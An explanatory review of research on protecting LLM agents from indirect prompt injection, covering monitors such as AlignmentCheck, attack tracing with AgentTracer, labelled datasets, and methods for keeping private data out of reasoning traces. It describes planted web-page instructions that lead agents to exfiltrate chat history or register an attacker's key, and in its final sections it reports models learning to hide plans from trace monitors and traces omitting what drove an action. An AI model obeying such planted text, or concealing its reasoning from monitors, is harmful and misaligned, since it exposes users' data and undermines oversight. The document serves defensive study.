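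*AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a model for judging agent runs, gives an example of such a change of goal. The agent first works out who has posted the most comments. It then notes an unusual hidden command in a tool's result, writes in its reasoning that it is now prioritising an urgent review, and starts sending messages to an unverified number. The reasoning shows that the agent has left the user's task, whereas someone who saw only the tool calls would have to know that the number was wrong to notice the problem.

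Monitoring tool calls alone can still catch many attacks, but it also raises many false alarms. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules, such as requiring an approval before any irreversible action, to recorded AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the runs without an attack. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because honest users also ask agents to move money.

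Part of the problem was that the recordings contained no approvals, so the rules could only flag risky kinds of action. Kekatos and colleagues got better results from rules that also checked where a payee's details had come from. Better records of tool calls could therefore remove some of the false alarms without access to the reasoning.

### How AlignmentCheck works

In April 2025, Meta released LlamaFirewall, a free set of security tools for agents that it also uses in its own products. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes three components. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that looks for hostile text in what the agent reads, CodeShield checks the code the agent writes for security flaws, and AlignmentCheck audits the agent's reasoning. The paper described AlignmentCheck as "still experimental" at release, so Meta's use of LlamaFirewall doesn't show that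 Meta relied on AlignmentCheck.

AlignmentCheck reads the user's original request, the reasoning trace, the tool calls and the agent's output. A second language model, Llama 4 Maverick, compares the agent's text and actions with the user's objective, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary *Cybersecurity for Agents*. Its prompt includes a few worked examples of this comparison. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation, the tool looks for contradictions and changes of goal across the whole run, so it can detect an instruction that would look harmless by itself.

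Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* explains the process using the example of an AI travel agent planning a beach holiday. The agent opens a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to collect the user's chat history and send it to an outside server. PromptGuard 2 scans the page first and discards it if the scan detects the attack. If PromptGuard 2 misses the attack, the agent may adopt the planted goal and start to summarise the chat history. AlignmentCheck compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request for a holiday plan and halts the run before the agent contacts the server, so the user gets no plan but no data is stolen. The example illustrates the design and is not a test result.

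The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025), a blog post, gives separate results for the components on AgentDojo:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

With both components, the agents completed 42.7% of their tasks, which The Daily Pac calls a modest drop. AlignmentCheck reads the tool calls as well as the trace, so the 2.9% result can't be attributed to the trace alone. Meta also says AlignmentCheck works with "opaque or black-box models". For those models, it would have to judge the run mainly from visible messages and tool calls.

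On a private Meta dataset, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks and raised a false alarm in 2.5% of harmless cases. Whether that is good enough depends on how common attacks are. If a fraction p of runs contains an attack, the share of alarms that are real is

0.83p / (0.83p + 0.025(1 − p))

If one run in ten contains an attack, 79% of the monitor's alarms are correct. That share falls to 3% if one run in a thousand contains an attack, which is probably closer to what a restaurant app would face. At that rate, a monitor that halts the run at every alarm would interrupt about 30 legitimate bookings for each attack it stopped.

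AlignmentCheck also needs more computing power than PromptGuard 2, because it uses a far larger model and reads more text. If it reread everything after each step, it would read 55 steps' worth of text over a run of ten equal steps (1 + 2 + … + 10). Storing earlier calculations can save some of this work, but the agent still has to wait for each verdict for the monitor to stop it in time.

### Later monitors and harder tests

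AgentDojo is an easy test for AlignmentCheck because the tasks are simple. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. A defence can therefore score well by distrusting every instruction that didn't come from the user, even though real agents have to follow many such instructions.

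The 60 tasks in AgentDyn all require replanning and contain helpful instructions from outside sources. Li and colleagues tested ten defences on them, including PromptGuard 2 but not AlignmentCheck. With GPT-4o, PromptGuard 2 reduced the attack success rate only from 37.8% to 27.2%. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 20.8%, because the software discards a tool's entire result when it detects an injection. AlignmentCheck might do better, since it judges what the agent does with an instruction instead of discarding the page. But it compares each step with the user's first request, so it might flag a legitimate step that wasn't in the request, such as fetching a login code from the user's email in order to buy shoes.

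*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a newer monitor that judges the complete run once, after the agent has drafted its final answer. Software copies each event to the monitor while the agent works normally. It then holds the draft until the monitor has made its decision, and releases or replaces it. This gives the monitor all the available evidence and should take less computation than checking every step. The monitor can keep private data out of the answer, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent, so an agent that can send messages or make payments would still need a check before each of those actions.

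Other defences clean the tool results before the agent reads them, so they don't need the trace. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that one such filter caught 99.53% of attacks on AgentDojo with no false alarms. That is better than AlignmentCheck's published figures, although the tests differ. But the AgentDyn results suggest that near-perfect scores on AgentDojo are weak evidence of how well a defence will work on harder tasks.

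### Tracing an attack back to its source

Even after an attack is stopped, the developer still has to find out which web page or email to remove. If nobody stopped it, the developer also has to find out what else the agent did. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reasoning in session logs for both tasks.

In their example, a user asks an agent to download software from a website and upload it to a code repository. An instruction planted on the website leads the agent to register the attacker's access key and later to clear its working memory. In between, the agent continues with the upload. An auditor who notices the cleared memory needs to find the access key, because the attacker can use it until someone revokes it. A method that follows data from one tool call to the next can't connect the cleared memory to the key, since the call that clears the memory takes no data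 from the earlier calls.

AgentTracer makes the connection in five steps:

1. It takes the suspicious tool call and finds the user request that came before it, so that it can ignore most of the log.
2. A language model reads the reasoning between the two. For each decision, it extracts the sources the agent relied on, the action the agent intended and the expected result. AgentTracer keeps only decisions that it can match to a successful tool call.
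3. It turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, targets and conditions. General knowledge about tasks fills the gaps. For example, permission to send a file includes permission to find and read it.
4. It marks each decision that goes beyond the list.
5. It follows the marked decisions backwards from the suspicious call. If they lead to outside content, such as a web page, it reports that content as the source of the injection.

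Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks, which they mixed into five months of ordinary logs with 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. In 94.17% of cases, it found the exact log line where the planted text entered. On average it recovered about 90% of the malicious tool calls, and about 94% of the calls it reported were malicious. In a comparison on 100 attacks, it found the entry point in 94% of cases, while the best of seven other methods found it in 76%.

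To find out what each part contributed, the researchers replaced the parts one at a time and ran the versions on another 100 attacks:

| Version | Attacks detected | Entry point found | Malicious calls recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete AgentTracer | 98% | 91% | 90.3% |
| Links calls by their order in time, not by the reasoning | 78% | 74% | 58.5% |
| Asks a language model what is permitted, without the list | 79% | 64% | 57.0% |

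Yao and colleagues use the second row to estimate what happens when an agent's reasoning is unavailable. The estimate is rough because linking each call to the next is a crude substitute, and a method designed for logs without reasoning might do better. The third row shows that the reasoning is of limited use to an auditor who doesn't know exactly what the user allowed. Removing the list of permissions reduced accuracy in finding the entry point by 27 percentage points, compared with 17 for removing the links from the reasoning.

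The researchers also checked 394 steps from runs without any attack. In 25 of them, the agent had departed from the user's request by mistake. AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of the other 369, or 3.52%. These errors matter less here than in a monitor that halts agents, because AgentTracer runs only after someone has found a suspicious call, and it reports an injection only if the marked steps lead back to outside content. But the 25 real mistakes show that an agent can drift from its task without an attacker, so a live monitor can't treat a change of goal in the trace as proof of an injection.

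AgentTracer requires logs with readable reasoning, which many developers don't have, but summaries of the reasoning might be enough. Half of the 600 attacks came from runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and AgentTracer found the entry point in 95% of those attacks. If the runs used OpenAI's own models, the logs would have contained summaries rather than full traces.

### AgentDrift's labelled runs

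Developers of monitors need examples that show where an attack begins and which steps it affects. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 synthetic runs in email, banking, web browsing, programming and medicine. Each of the 71,024 steps includes the agent's thought, its tool call and the result. A label marks the step as harmless, as the point where a successful injection entered, as hijacked, or as the point where the agent encountered and resisted an injection.

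The attacks follow three patterns. In a full hijack, the agent serves the attacker from the injection until the end of the run. In a partial hijack, it obeys for one or two steps, notices the problem and returns to the user's task. In a delayed attack, it continues the user's task for a while, then takes a single malicious step. Some harmless runs contain legitimate requests that look suspicious, such as forwarding a document to the company's own auditors.

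Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a deliberately simple detector to see how many attacks it could find without following the sequence of steps. It used six features, including the length of the run and whether the agent contacted an outside address:

| Kind of run | Flagged as an attack |
|---|---|
| Full hijack | 88.0% |
| Delayed attack | 23.1% |
| Partial hijack | 8.2% |
| Attack that the agent resisted | 18.7% |
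| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 11.6% |
| Ordinary harmless run | 10.5% |

Overall, the detector caught 55.4% of the attacks. It flagged partial hijacks less often than ordinary harmless runs, so its alarms were misleading for that pattern. The results don't test whether a monitor that reads each thought in order would do better, but it should, because an agent that recovers from a partial hijack explains what went wrong.

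A language model that read complete runs also made serious errors. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, which had generated the data, to check the data's quality. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 suspicious-looking harmless runs, often on the grounds that they should be labelled malicious. When the researchers reviewed a sample themselves, they found the labels correct in 99.6% of runs. Llama 3.3 is an older model, and it was checking data rather than guarding an agent, but a monitor that made the same error would stop an accountant's agent whenever a genuine invoice arrived.

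AgentDrift probably makes hijacked agents easier to recognise from their reasoning than they are in practice. For full hijacks, the researchers instructed the generating model to write thoughts that showed the agent believing the planted text. A monitor trained on these runs would learn to recognise hijacked agents by statements of their new goal. It could also learn irrelevant patterns, because most of the invented people outside the email runs appear in only one kind of run. A program that only looked up who was in each run classified 86.1% of the test cases correctly. Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore recommend replacing the names with placeholders or testing on people who don't appear in the training data.

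### When the reasoning is missing or misleading

A hijacked agent may act without writing down a new goal. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on copies of sites such as Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. Each attack paired persuasive text with a button or link, and succeeded if the agent clicked on it. Agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs (25%), ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. A single click takes so little planning that an agent might not explain it in its trace. A monitor that read only the trace would then have nothing to compare with the user's request, but one that also saw the click could check where the link led.

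A trace can also leave out what drove the action. Yao and colleagues cite *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and others gave models multiple-choice examples where the right answer was always option A. This pattern influenced the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention it. These were older models that reasoned only when asked to, but the same problem could affect an agent. If a restaurant's listing persuades the booking agent to choose it, the trace might mention only the menu and the walking distance.

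AgentTracer partly allows for this by ignoring reasoning that it can't match to a real tool call. That filters out actions the agent only planned or made up, but it can't recover reasons the agent never wrote down. Training a model to keep private facts out of its trace could create more gaps, so protecting privacy could make monitoring harder.

Developers who receive only a summary face another source of error, since Panfilov and colleagues found that some summaries misrepresented the reasoning. Even an accurate summary leaves out most of the trace. An agent may adopt a planted goal in one sentence of a ten-page trace, and if the summarising model omits that sentence as a minor detail, the developer's monitor never receives it.

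Monitors can be misled too, so a clean verdict doesn't prove that a run was safe. Developers still need to restrict what the agent can do.

### Who should see the trace

If hidden traces can contain evidence of an attack, someone has to be able to read them. Providers, their customers and outside researchers have different claims to access.

Providers can monitor raw traces without showing them to anyone. Because they serve many customers, they could also notice the same planted text in hundreds of unrelated runs. Keeping the trace private prevents a scammer from using it to improve an attack. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 guides cite distillation and misuse, not monitoring, as the reasons for their restrictions.

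*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025 by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and universities, makes the best-known case for monitoring traces. It argues that readable reasoning is a valuable but fragile way to oversee AI systems, because new training methods or model designs could make the reasoning less informative. It urges developers of leading models to measure how well monitors can use the traces, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train models and whether to release them. A provider could do all of this without giving its customers any traces.

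If only the provider monitors the trace, customers must trust its judgement about what is dangerous. That judgement can be wrong, as it was when Anthropic saw no security implications in the replay of encrypted blocks. Providers also know less than developers about what each agent is allowed to do. For example, a hospital knows which clinics are entitled to receive a patient's record, but the provider may see only an unfamiliar address.

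Developers have the strongest practical claim to read the trace after an incident, when they need to find out which document misled the agent, which users were affected and whether the agent sent any data. Encryption can make this impossible. If a hospital forbids the provider to retain data, the hospital may hold the only copy of the trace but need the provider's key to read it. The provider could solve this by decrypting the log for a customer that reports an attack and proves that it owns the log.

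If developers could read every trace, so could scammers who sign up as developers, and readable traces in logs would expose private data to more people. A provider could instead report that the agent's goal changed at step 4, after it read a particular web page. That would help a developer remove the page without revealing how the agent judges other pages. But the developer would be relying on another summary of the hidden trace, and couldn't check whether it was accurate.

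The people whose data is at stake have their own interests, because the developer may have exposed it. Few would want to read a long trace, and they would benefit more from knowing what the agent sent and to whom, which the tool calls already record. The trace matters to them if the developer blames an attacker and they suspect that the agent leaked their data by itself.

Outside researchers want access to hidden traces to test providers' claims. Panfilov and colleagues could compare summaries with hidden traces only because they had found a way around the encryption, which the providers have since closed. DeepSeek and Mistral allow such checks by publishing their traces, but findings about their models may not apply to those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Privacy is a weak reason to refuse researchers, since they can run agents on data about invented people, as most of the studies of leaks have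 done. Distillation is a stronger objection to public access than to access for a few approved researchers, who could sign a contract not to train models on the traces.

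## Keeping private data out of the trace

Nobody can extract, log or forward a private fact from a trace that doesn't contain it. Researchers have tried to keep such facts out at three points: after the model reasons, while it reasons, and during training. In tests by Green and colleagues, a model wrote "The user's age is 34" in its trace and then refused to share the age. A good method would keep the age out of the trace but still let the model give it to a doctor's surgery that needs it.

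### Placeholders after the reasoning

Green and colleagues designed a method called RANA, for "Reason, Anonymise, Answer". The model writes its trace as usual, including sentences such as "The user's age is 34". When it reaches the marker that ends the reasoning, the software pauses it and sends the trace to GPT-4o mini, which picks out the personal data. The software replaces each item with a placeholder, so the sentence becomes "The user's age is <age>". The model then writes its answer from the altered trace.

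The table gives eight models' results on the test in which a model decides whether to share one field of an invented profile. Privacy here refers only to the answers. The models whose names begin with R1 are Llama and Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Model | Utility before | Utility with RANA | Privacy before | Privacy with RANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama 8B | 85% | 72% | 72% | 78% |
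| R1-Llama 70B | 85% | 70% | 89% | 92% |
| R1-Qwen 14B | 82% | 67% | 88% | 92% |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 76% | 64% | 92% | 94% |
| QwQ 32B | 80% | 78% | 87% | 87% |
| s1 32B | 77% | 67% | 86% | 86% |
| s1.1 32B | 86% | 83% | 68% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 66% | 95% | 95% |

RANA raised the privacy of the answers by 3.13 points on average and lowered their utility by 8.13. These scores don't measure its main effect, which is on the trace. Most of these models had put private data in about half of their traces, and RANA removes whatever private data GPT-4o mini recognises. Green and colleagues believe utility fell because the placeholders make the models more cautious in general, so they also withhold facts that they should share.

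The answers from QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and s1 became no more private. In the experiment where the researchers changed a fact in the trace but not in the profile, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 were the least influenced of all the models and consistently took the fact from the profile. A placeholder in the trace therefore made no difference to their answers, because the profile still gave the age as 34. The researchers don't explain the result for s1, which lost ten points of utility with no gain in the privacy of its answers.

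RANA also changes only what the model writes before the end marker, so it would not have caught a leak that occurred in one run without it. In that run, the researchers had replaced the whole trace with a statement that the thinking was finished, but the model started reasoning again after the marker and wrote "The user's age is 34."

*Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* raises another objection, that RANA only moves the risk to the model that does the redacting. If that model belongs to an outside company, the company receives every private fact in the trace. Developers can avoid this by running the redacting model on their own servers. But they can't use RANA if they receive the trace as an encrypted block, so the reasoning model's provider would have to apply it for them.

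### Filters for finding the data

RANA can replace only what its detector finds. Ahrend and colleagues compared several possible detectors on replies from the six models in their leakage experiment. The simplest used rules to match patterns, such as an @ sign for an email address or 12 to 19 digits for a card number. A classifier trained on 2,220 examples with and without personal data labelled each reply based on its wording. GLiNER2, an entity recogniser with 205 million parameters, searched for text that fits a description such as "full name". The researchers also had a language model, either OpenAI's o4-mini or Claude Opus, judge each reply.

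Age was not among the 11 types of data in the test, so the results don't show how well these filters would catch "The user's age is 34". The rules would miss it, because a two-digit number has no distinctive pattern. They might also flag harmless text such as "gluten-free", because the rule for social security numbers looks for a hyphen. An entity recogniser or a judging model could at least look for ages if the developer asked it to.

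Ahrend and colleagues gave each filter an F1 score, which combines the share of leaks it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. They also calculated a version that gives more weight to dangerous data:

F1(risk) = Σ wₖ F1ₖ / Σ wₖ

Here k is a type of data. Its weight wₖ is 1 for the four least sensitive types (such as names), 3 for five types (such as phone numbers), and 9 for card numbers and social security numbers. The weights add up to 4 + 15 + 18 = 37, so the last two types determine almost half of the score.

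| Filter | Average F1, all types equal | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Trained classifier | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as judge | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Claude Opus was the best at detecting personal data overall, but it sometimes missed the most dangerous items, which GLiNER2 was better at catching. The ranking also depended on which model had written the reply. Claude Opus's risk-weighted score was nearly perfect on replies from Llama 3.3 and Mixtral but only 0.26 on those from DeepSeek-R1, where the simple rules scored highest at 0.64, just ahead of GLiNER2 at 0.62. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning presents the data in altered forms that are harder to recognise. No filter was best for every model, but GLiNER2 came first or second for all six, so it is a sensible default for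 a developer who may switch models.

A judging model can also leak private data. During development, the researchers found that their judge tended to repeat its instructions and write long replies, which could expose the data again. They solved this by restricting it to short replies in a fixed format.

All these tests count exact copies of a value, so a filter that catches "34" may still miss "in their mid-thirties". Conclusions that an agent draws from several tool results are even harder to filter. Qiao and colleagues point out that such a conclusion appears in none of the individual results, so a filter would have to decide whether the task required it.

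### Steering the model away from leaks

A filter removes a private fact after the model writes it, whereas steering changes the model's internal activations to make it less likely to write the fact at all. *SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on the same invented profiles that Green and colleagues used.

They first ran each model on 15% of the questions and sorted the results by whether the trace leaked a field that the situation did not call for. For each question, they recorded the activations h at the last token of the input, just before the model starts to write. They then subtracted the average for the questions without a leak from the average for those with one, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction v that points towards leaking. When the model handles a new question, the software changes its activations to

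h′ = h + λv

where λ sets the strength of the change. Since v points towards leaking, λ has to be negative to steer the model away from it. The researchers used another 15% of the questions to choose λ and the remaining 70%, or 2,912 questions, for the test.

| Model | Traces that leaked, before | With steering | Utility before | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 72.7% | 59.5% | 81.2% | 84.3% |
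| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% | 71.0% |
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | 7.7% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Batra and colleagues describe these as reductions of 18.2%, 17.9% and 31.2%, but those figures are relative to each model's starting point, and the reductions in percentage points are 13.2, 6.9 and 2.4. The 31.2% reduction is the least useful because it came from the smallest model, which could hardly do the task in the first place. QwQ's result is the most encouraging because its utility did not suffer, but it still leaked private data in well over half of its traces.

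The direction v may also partly reflect which field the question was about, because the questions that led to leaks differed from the others in subject as well as outcome. All the questions came from the same 20 profiles and eight scenarios, and *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* notes that the study does not establish whether steering works on other kinds of task.

The change affects only one token in the model's last layer. If the software changes that layer's output, as the description suggests, it can directly influence only the first token of the trace, because the model doesn't use that output to calculate later tokens. A different first word could still lead to a trace that begins with a question about whether the restaurant needs the age, instead of a statement of the age. In a separate analysis, the activations of leaking and non-leaking questions differed most a few layers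 before the end, so steering there might have more effect.

Steering requires access to the model's internal calculations, which developers have only for open-weight models. Developers who use a commercial service can instead remove private facts before the model receives them. Batra and colleagues describe an existing system, PAPILLON, in which a small model on the user's side rewrites each request before a larger outside model processes it. It reduced leakage of personal data to 7.5% and preserved the quality of 85.5% of responses. If the outside model never receives the number 34, it can't write it in its trace, but the small model has to recognise when the task needs the number.

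### Training on traces without private data

*Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* describes fine-tuning models (training them further) on examples of reasoning that leaves out personal data. Each of the 350 examples includes a medical or financial question, the correct answer and a trace that reaches that answer without personal details. The researchers generated the examples with the help of GPT-4o. They trained only 0.1% to 1% of each model's parameters, which they could do on rented consumer-level hardware.

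For comparison, they gave the original models a long instruction that listed types of personal data and told them to reason only with placeholders. The fine-tuned models received a shorter privacy instruction, so their results reflect both the training and that instruction. The researchers measured what share of the trace's tokens contained personal data, and GPT-4o mini rated the trace's privacy from 0 to 100. The table leaves out a fifth model, QwQ, because its published reduction in leakage is larger than its starting value.

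| Model | Personal data in trace: original | Fine-tuned | Long instruction | Privacy rating: original | Fine-tuned | Long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.0% | 0.1% | 5.8% | 93.1 | 96.9 | 98.6 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 6.8% | 1.5% | 7.6% | 60.2 | 82.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 66.5 | 91.7 | 79.9 |
| Phi-4 | 12.1% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 84.6 | 90.4 | 99.0 |

The 2026 conference version of *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* concludes that the instruction is enough for models that follow instructions well, while weaker ones need training. The ratings support this, but by token count, fine-tuning worked better for all four models, and the long instruction slightly increased the personal data in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The researchers warn that their count may miss some personal data or include harmless text, so neither measure is conclusive. The other studies give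 little reason to rely on such instructions, since Green and colleagues and Otroshi Shahreza both found that models mostly ignored them in their reasoning.

A leak can also be serious when personal data makes up only a small share of the trace. A single mention of the user's age, 34, is enough to reveal it, but makes up only about 0.3% of a 350-token trace. The models' utility stayed above 95 out of 100 in every condition, but they scored at least 97 without any treatment, so the questions were probably too easy to reveal much damage to their reasoning.

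The fine-tuned models might not even remove the example sentence. In one training example, the trace states a patient's age because the dataset doesn't count age as private, although the long instruction given to the other models does. Any fixed list has this weakness because contextual privacy depends on who receives the fact. A model that has learned a list will apply it the same way to a doctor and a restaurant.

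Qiao and colleagues trained a model to avoid leaking conclusions that it pieces together from several sources. Their method, TOP-Align, combines fine-tuning on good examples with training on pairs of better and worse responses. They measured the results with H, a score that combines task completion and leak avoidance. On 500 cases held out from training, TOP-Align raised H by 16.2 points, while privacy instructions alone raised it by 5.0 on average. But H covers only leaks in the answer, so these figures don't show whether the conclusions still appeared in the trace.

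### Training models to follow instructions while they reason

*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* describes a more general approach, training models to follow any instruction about their reasoning. If models put private data in their traces because they ignore instructions while reasoning, this training should also make them follow privacy instructions. To test this, the researchers used training data that had nothing to do with privacy.

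The researchers started with DeepSeek-R1's solutions to school mathematics problems. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote each trace to follow a randomly chosen instruction. Some instructions set a format, such as a bulleted list. Others asked for a style, such as the voice of Albert Einstein, or a type of reasoning, such as working by elimination. The first 1,000 examples had instructions only for the trace, the next 1,000 had instructions for the answer, and the last 1,000 had instructions for both, such as reasoning in one language and answering in another.

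Training Qwen3 8B on the trace alone raised the share of instructions it followed about its trace from 39% to 76%, but lowered the share it followed about its answer from 87% to 47%. The researchers therefore trained two adapters for each model, which are small sets of extra parameters that software can add or remove without changing the rest of the model. One adapter is active while the model writes its trace. When the model reaches the marker that ends the trace, the software switches to the other adapter, which is better at following instructions about the answer. With both adapters, Qwen3 8B followed 76% of instructions about its trace and 86% of those about its answer. The switch took about 13 milliseconds in a run of 13 seconds.

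The researchers tested six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on two privacy benchmarks. In PasswordEval, the model has confidential information that it may reveal only to a user who gives the right password. It must not write the password anywhere, and its trace must not mention the information. PEEP contains 2,062 real conversations with chatbots in which private details are marked, and the model must not repeat those details. The privacy scores below combine the trace and the answer. The last two columns give the share of mathematics problems the models solved on a separate test.

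| Model | PasswordEval privacy: before | After | PEEP privacy: before | After | Mathematics: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 42.1% | 22.6% | 35.1% | 43.4% | 28.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.2% | 54.1% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 40.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.1% | 85.1% | 52.5% | 65.7% | 41.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.2% | 93.1% | 56.4% | 87.9% | 45.0% | 28.0% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 27.1% | 51.7% | 40.0% | 74.0% | 34.9% | 19.6% |
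| Phi-4 14B | 74.4% | 90.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |

Privacy rose by an average of 21.7 points on PasswordEval and 22.7 on PEEP. The largest gain was 51.9 points, for Qwen3 14B on PasswordEval. The training data contained nothing about privacy, so these gains are good evidence that poor instruction-following causes many of the leaks in traces. A developer who asked such a model for placeholders could expect to get "The user's age is <age>" much more often. The smallest Qwen model became less private on PasswordEval, which the researchers attribute to its size and the small amount of training data.

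The answers became less private, although the combined scores don't show it. On PEEP, the average score for traces rose from 15% to 65%, while the average for answers fell from 78% to 74%, and five of the six models gave less private answers than before. On PasswordEval, the score for answers fell from 83% to 71%, mainly because of the smallest model. A hospital that stores its assistant's traces might accept this tradeoff, but a user whose trace nobody reads would be worse off.

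Training made the models much worse at reasoning. On average, they solved 38% of the mathematics problems before training and 22% afterwards. Their usefulness on the privacy benchmarks fell less. On PasswordEval, four of the six models became slightly or clearly better at revealing the information to users with the right password. The researchers see a general conflict between reasoning well and following instructions, which other studies have also found. They suspect that their small training set made it worse, and expect that companies could reduce the loss by including such examples in their much larger training runs.

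They also compared their method with an ideal form of RANA that knew exactly which values were private. For Qwen3 14B on PasswordEval, this version reached 100% privacy, compared with 93% for the trained model. But it correctly revealed the information to authorised users in only 65% of cases, compared with 83% for the trained model. Real filters don't have a list of the private values, so RANA would do worse in practice.

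A more obedient model might also be more willing to obey an attacker. The researchers tested this by asking the models to repeat their reasoning in the answer, as Green and colleagues had done. Under this attack, the trained models' answers were 3.5 points more private on average, though only three of the six models improved significantly and Phi-4 14B became clearly worse. The attack reduced Phi-4 14B's privacy less after training than before, so its poor result came from answers that were leakier even without the attack, rather than from greater obedience to the attacker.

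### Private traces and trace monitors

Monitoring depends on the model writing down what it is doing. In 2025 OpenAI research by Bowen Baker and others, models penalised for misbehaviour that a monitor found in their traces could learn to hide it by no longer mentioning their plans. Korbak and others warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that even training pressure on the style and format of traces could make them less reliable for monitoring.

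Privacy training similarly tries to produce a model that uses a fact without writing it down. This does no harm when the fact is the user's age. But suppose a restaurant's listing tricks the booking agent into sending out the user's health notes. If the agent writes in its trace that it will put <health notes> in the special requests field because of an instruction in the listing, a monitor can still recognise the attack. If the agent has learned to avoid mentioning health at all, it may write only that it is filling in the form. Placeholders therefore seem safer for monitoring than leaving the subject out, although neither training study tested this.

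*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* responds to these warnings by saying that its training rewards models for following a user's explicit instructions. It doesn't penalise any behaviour or involve a monitor. The researchers also chose to train on examples because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in Baker's experiments, might affect monitoring. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much training pressure a trace can take before it becomes less informative.

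This is a reasonable answer to Baker's finding, since the models had no reason to learn to hide misbehaviour, but a weaker one to Korbak's warning, because the training examples did put pressure on the style and format of the trace. It also doesn't address the risk that, after training, a model that follows any instruction about its reasoning could follow one from a dishonest user or a planted web page to leave out information a monitor needs.

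### How well models control their traces

Leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning traces in early 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks that included instructions about the trace, such as to avoid certain words or reason only in lower case. The leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 2.7% of instructions about its trace but 61.9% of those about its output, according to a summary of the research by the LessWrong user abhayesian.

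OpenAI considers this lack of control good for safety, but it is also why requests for placeholders so often fail. Models also had less control when they reasoned for longer or received more reinforcement learning. In one small open-weight model, control fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased their control slightly.

Models may not stay this bad at controlling their traces. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a study for the AI evaluation group METR, fine-tuned four open-weight models on 240 examples of traces that followed instructions. On a different set of instructions, their average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. So little training is unlikely to have taught the models a new skill, so they probably already had some of this ability. Nishimura-Gasparian also notes that compliance rose from 2.6% in GPT-5 to 6.0% in GPT-5.1 and 15.4%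 in GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI seemed unsure why. A company could therefore make its models better at controlling their traces without intending to. The study did not test whether the fine-tuned models became harder to monitor.

In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) looked for a link between how well a model can control its reasoning trace and how easily it can be monitored. They tested 12 models, distinguishing between leaving something out of a trace, adding something to it, and changing its style. They also measured how well a separate monitor could work out from each model's trace what had influenced its answer, which steps it had taken or how it would behave. They then calculated the rank correlation ρ between control and monitorability. A ρ of −1 would mean that the models with the most control are the hardest to monitor, and a ρ of 1 that they are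 the easiest.

The difference was clearest on physics questions, where the monitor had to identify the theorems the model had used. Models better at adding text or changing their style were easier to monitor (ρ between 0.29 and 0.74), while models better at avoiding a given word (ρ = −0.55) or the first person (ρ = −0.37) were harder to monitor. The same pattern was weaker in a test with hints planted in science questions. In the other four tests, the correlations were mostly weak or mixed, and in one of them every kind of control correlated with easier monitoring.

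With only 12 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.59 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so even the −0.55 could be due to chance. Van Deventer and colleagues present the figures as descriptive and don't claim that control causes poor monitoring. Still, the ability to leave things out, which privacy most obviously requires, sometimes went with less informative traces. The ability to change style, which is much of what *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* trains, mostly did not.

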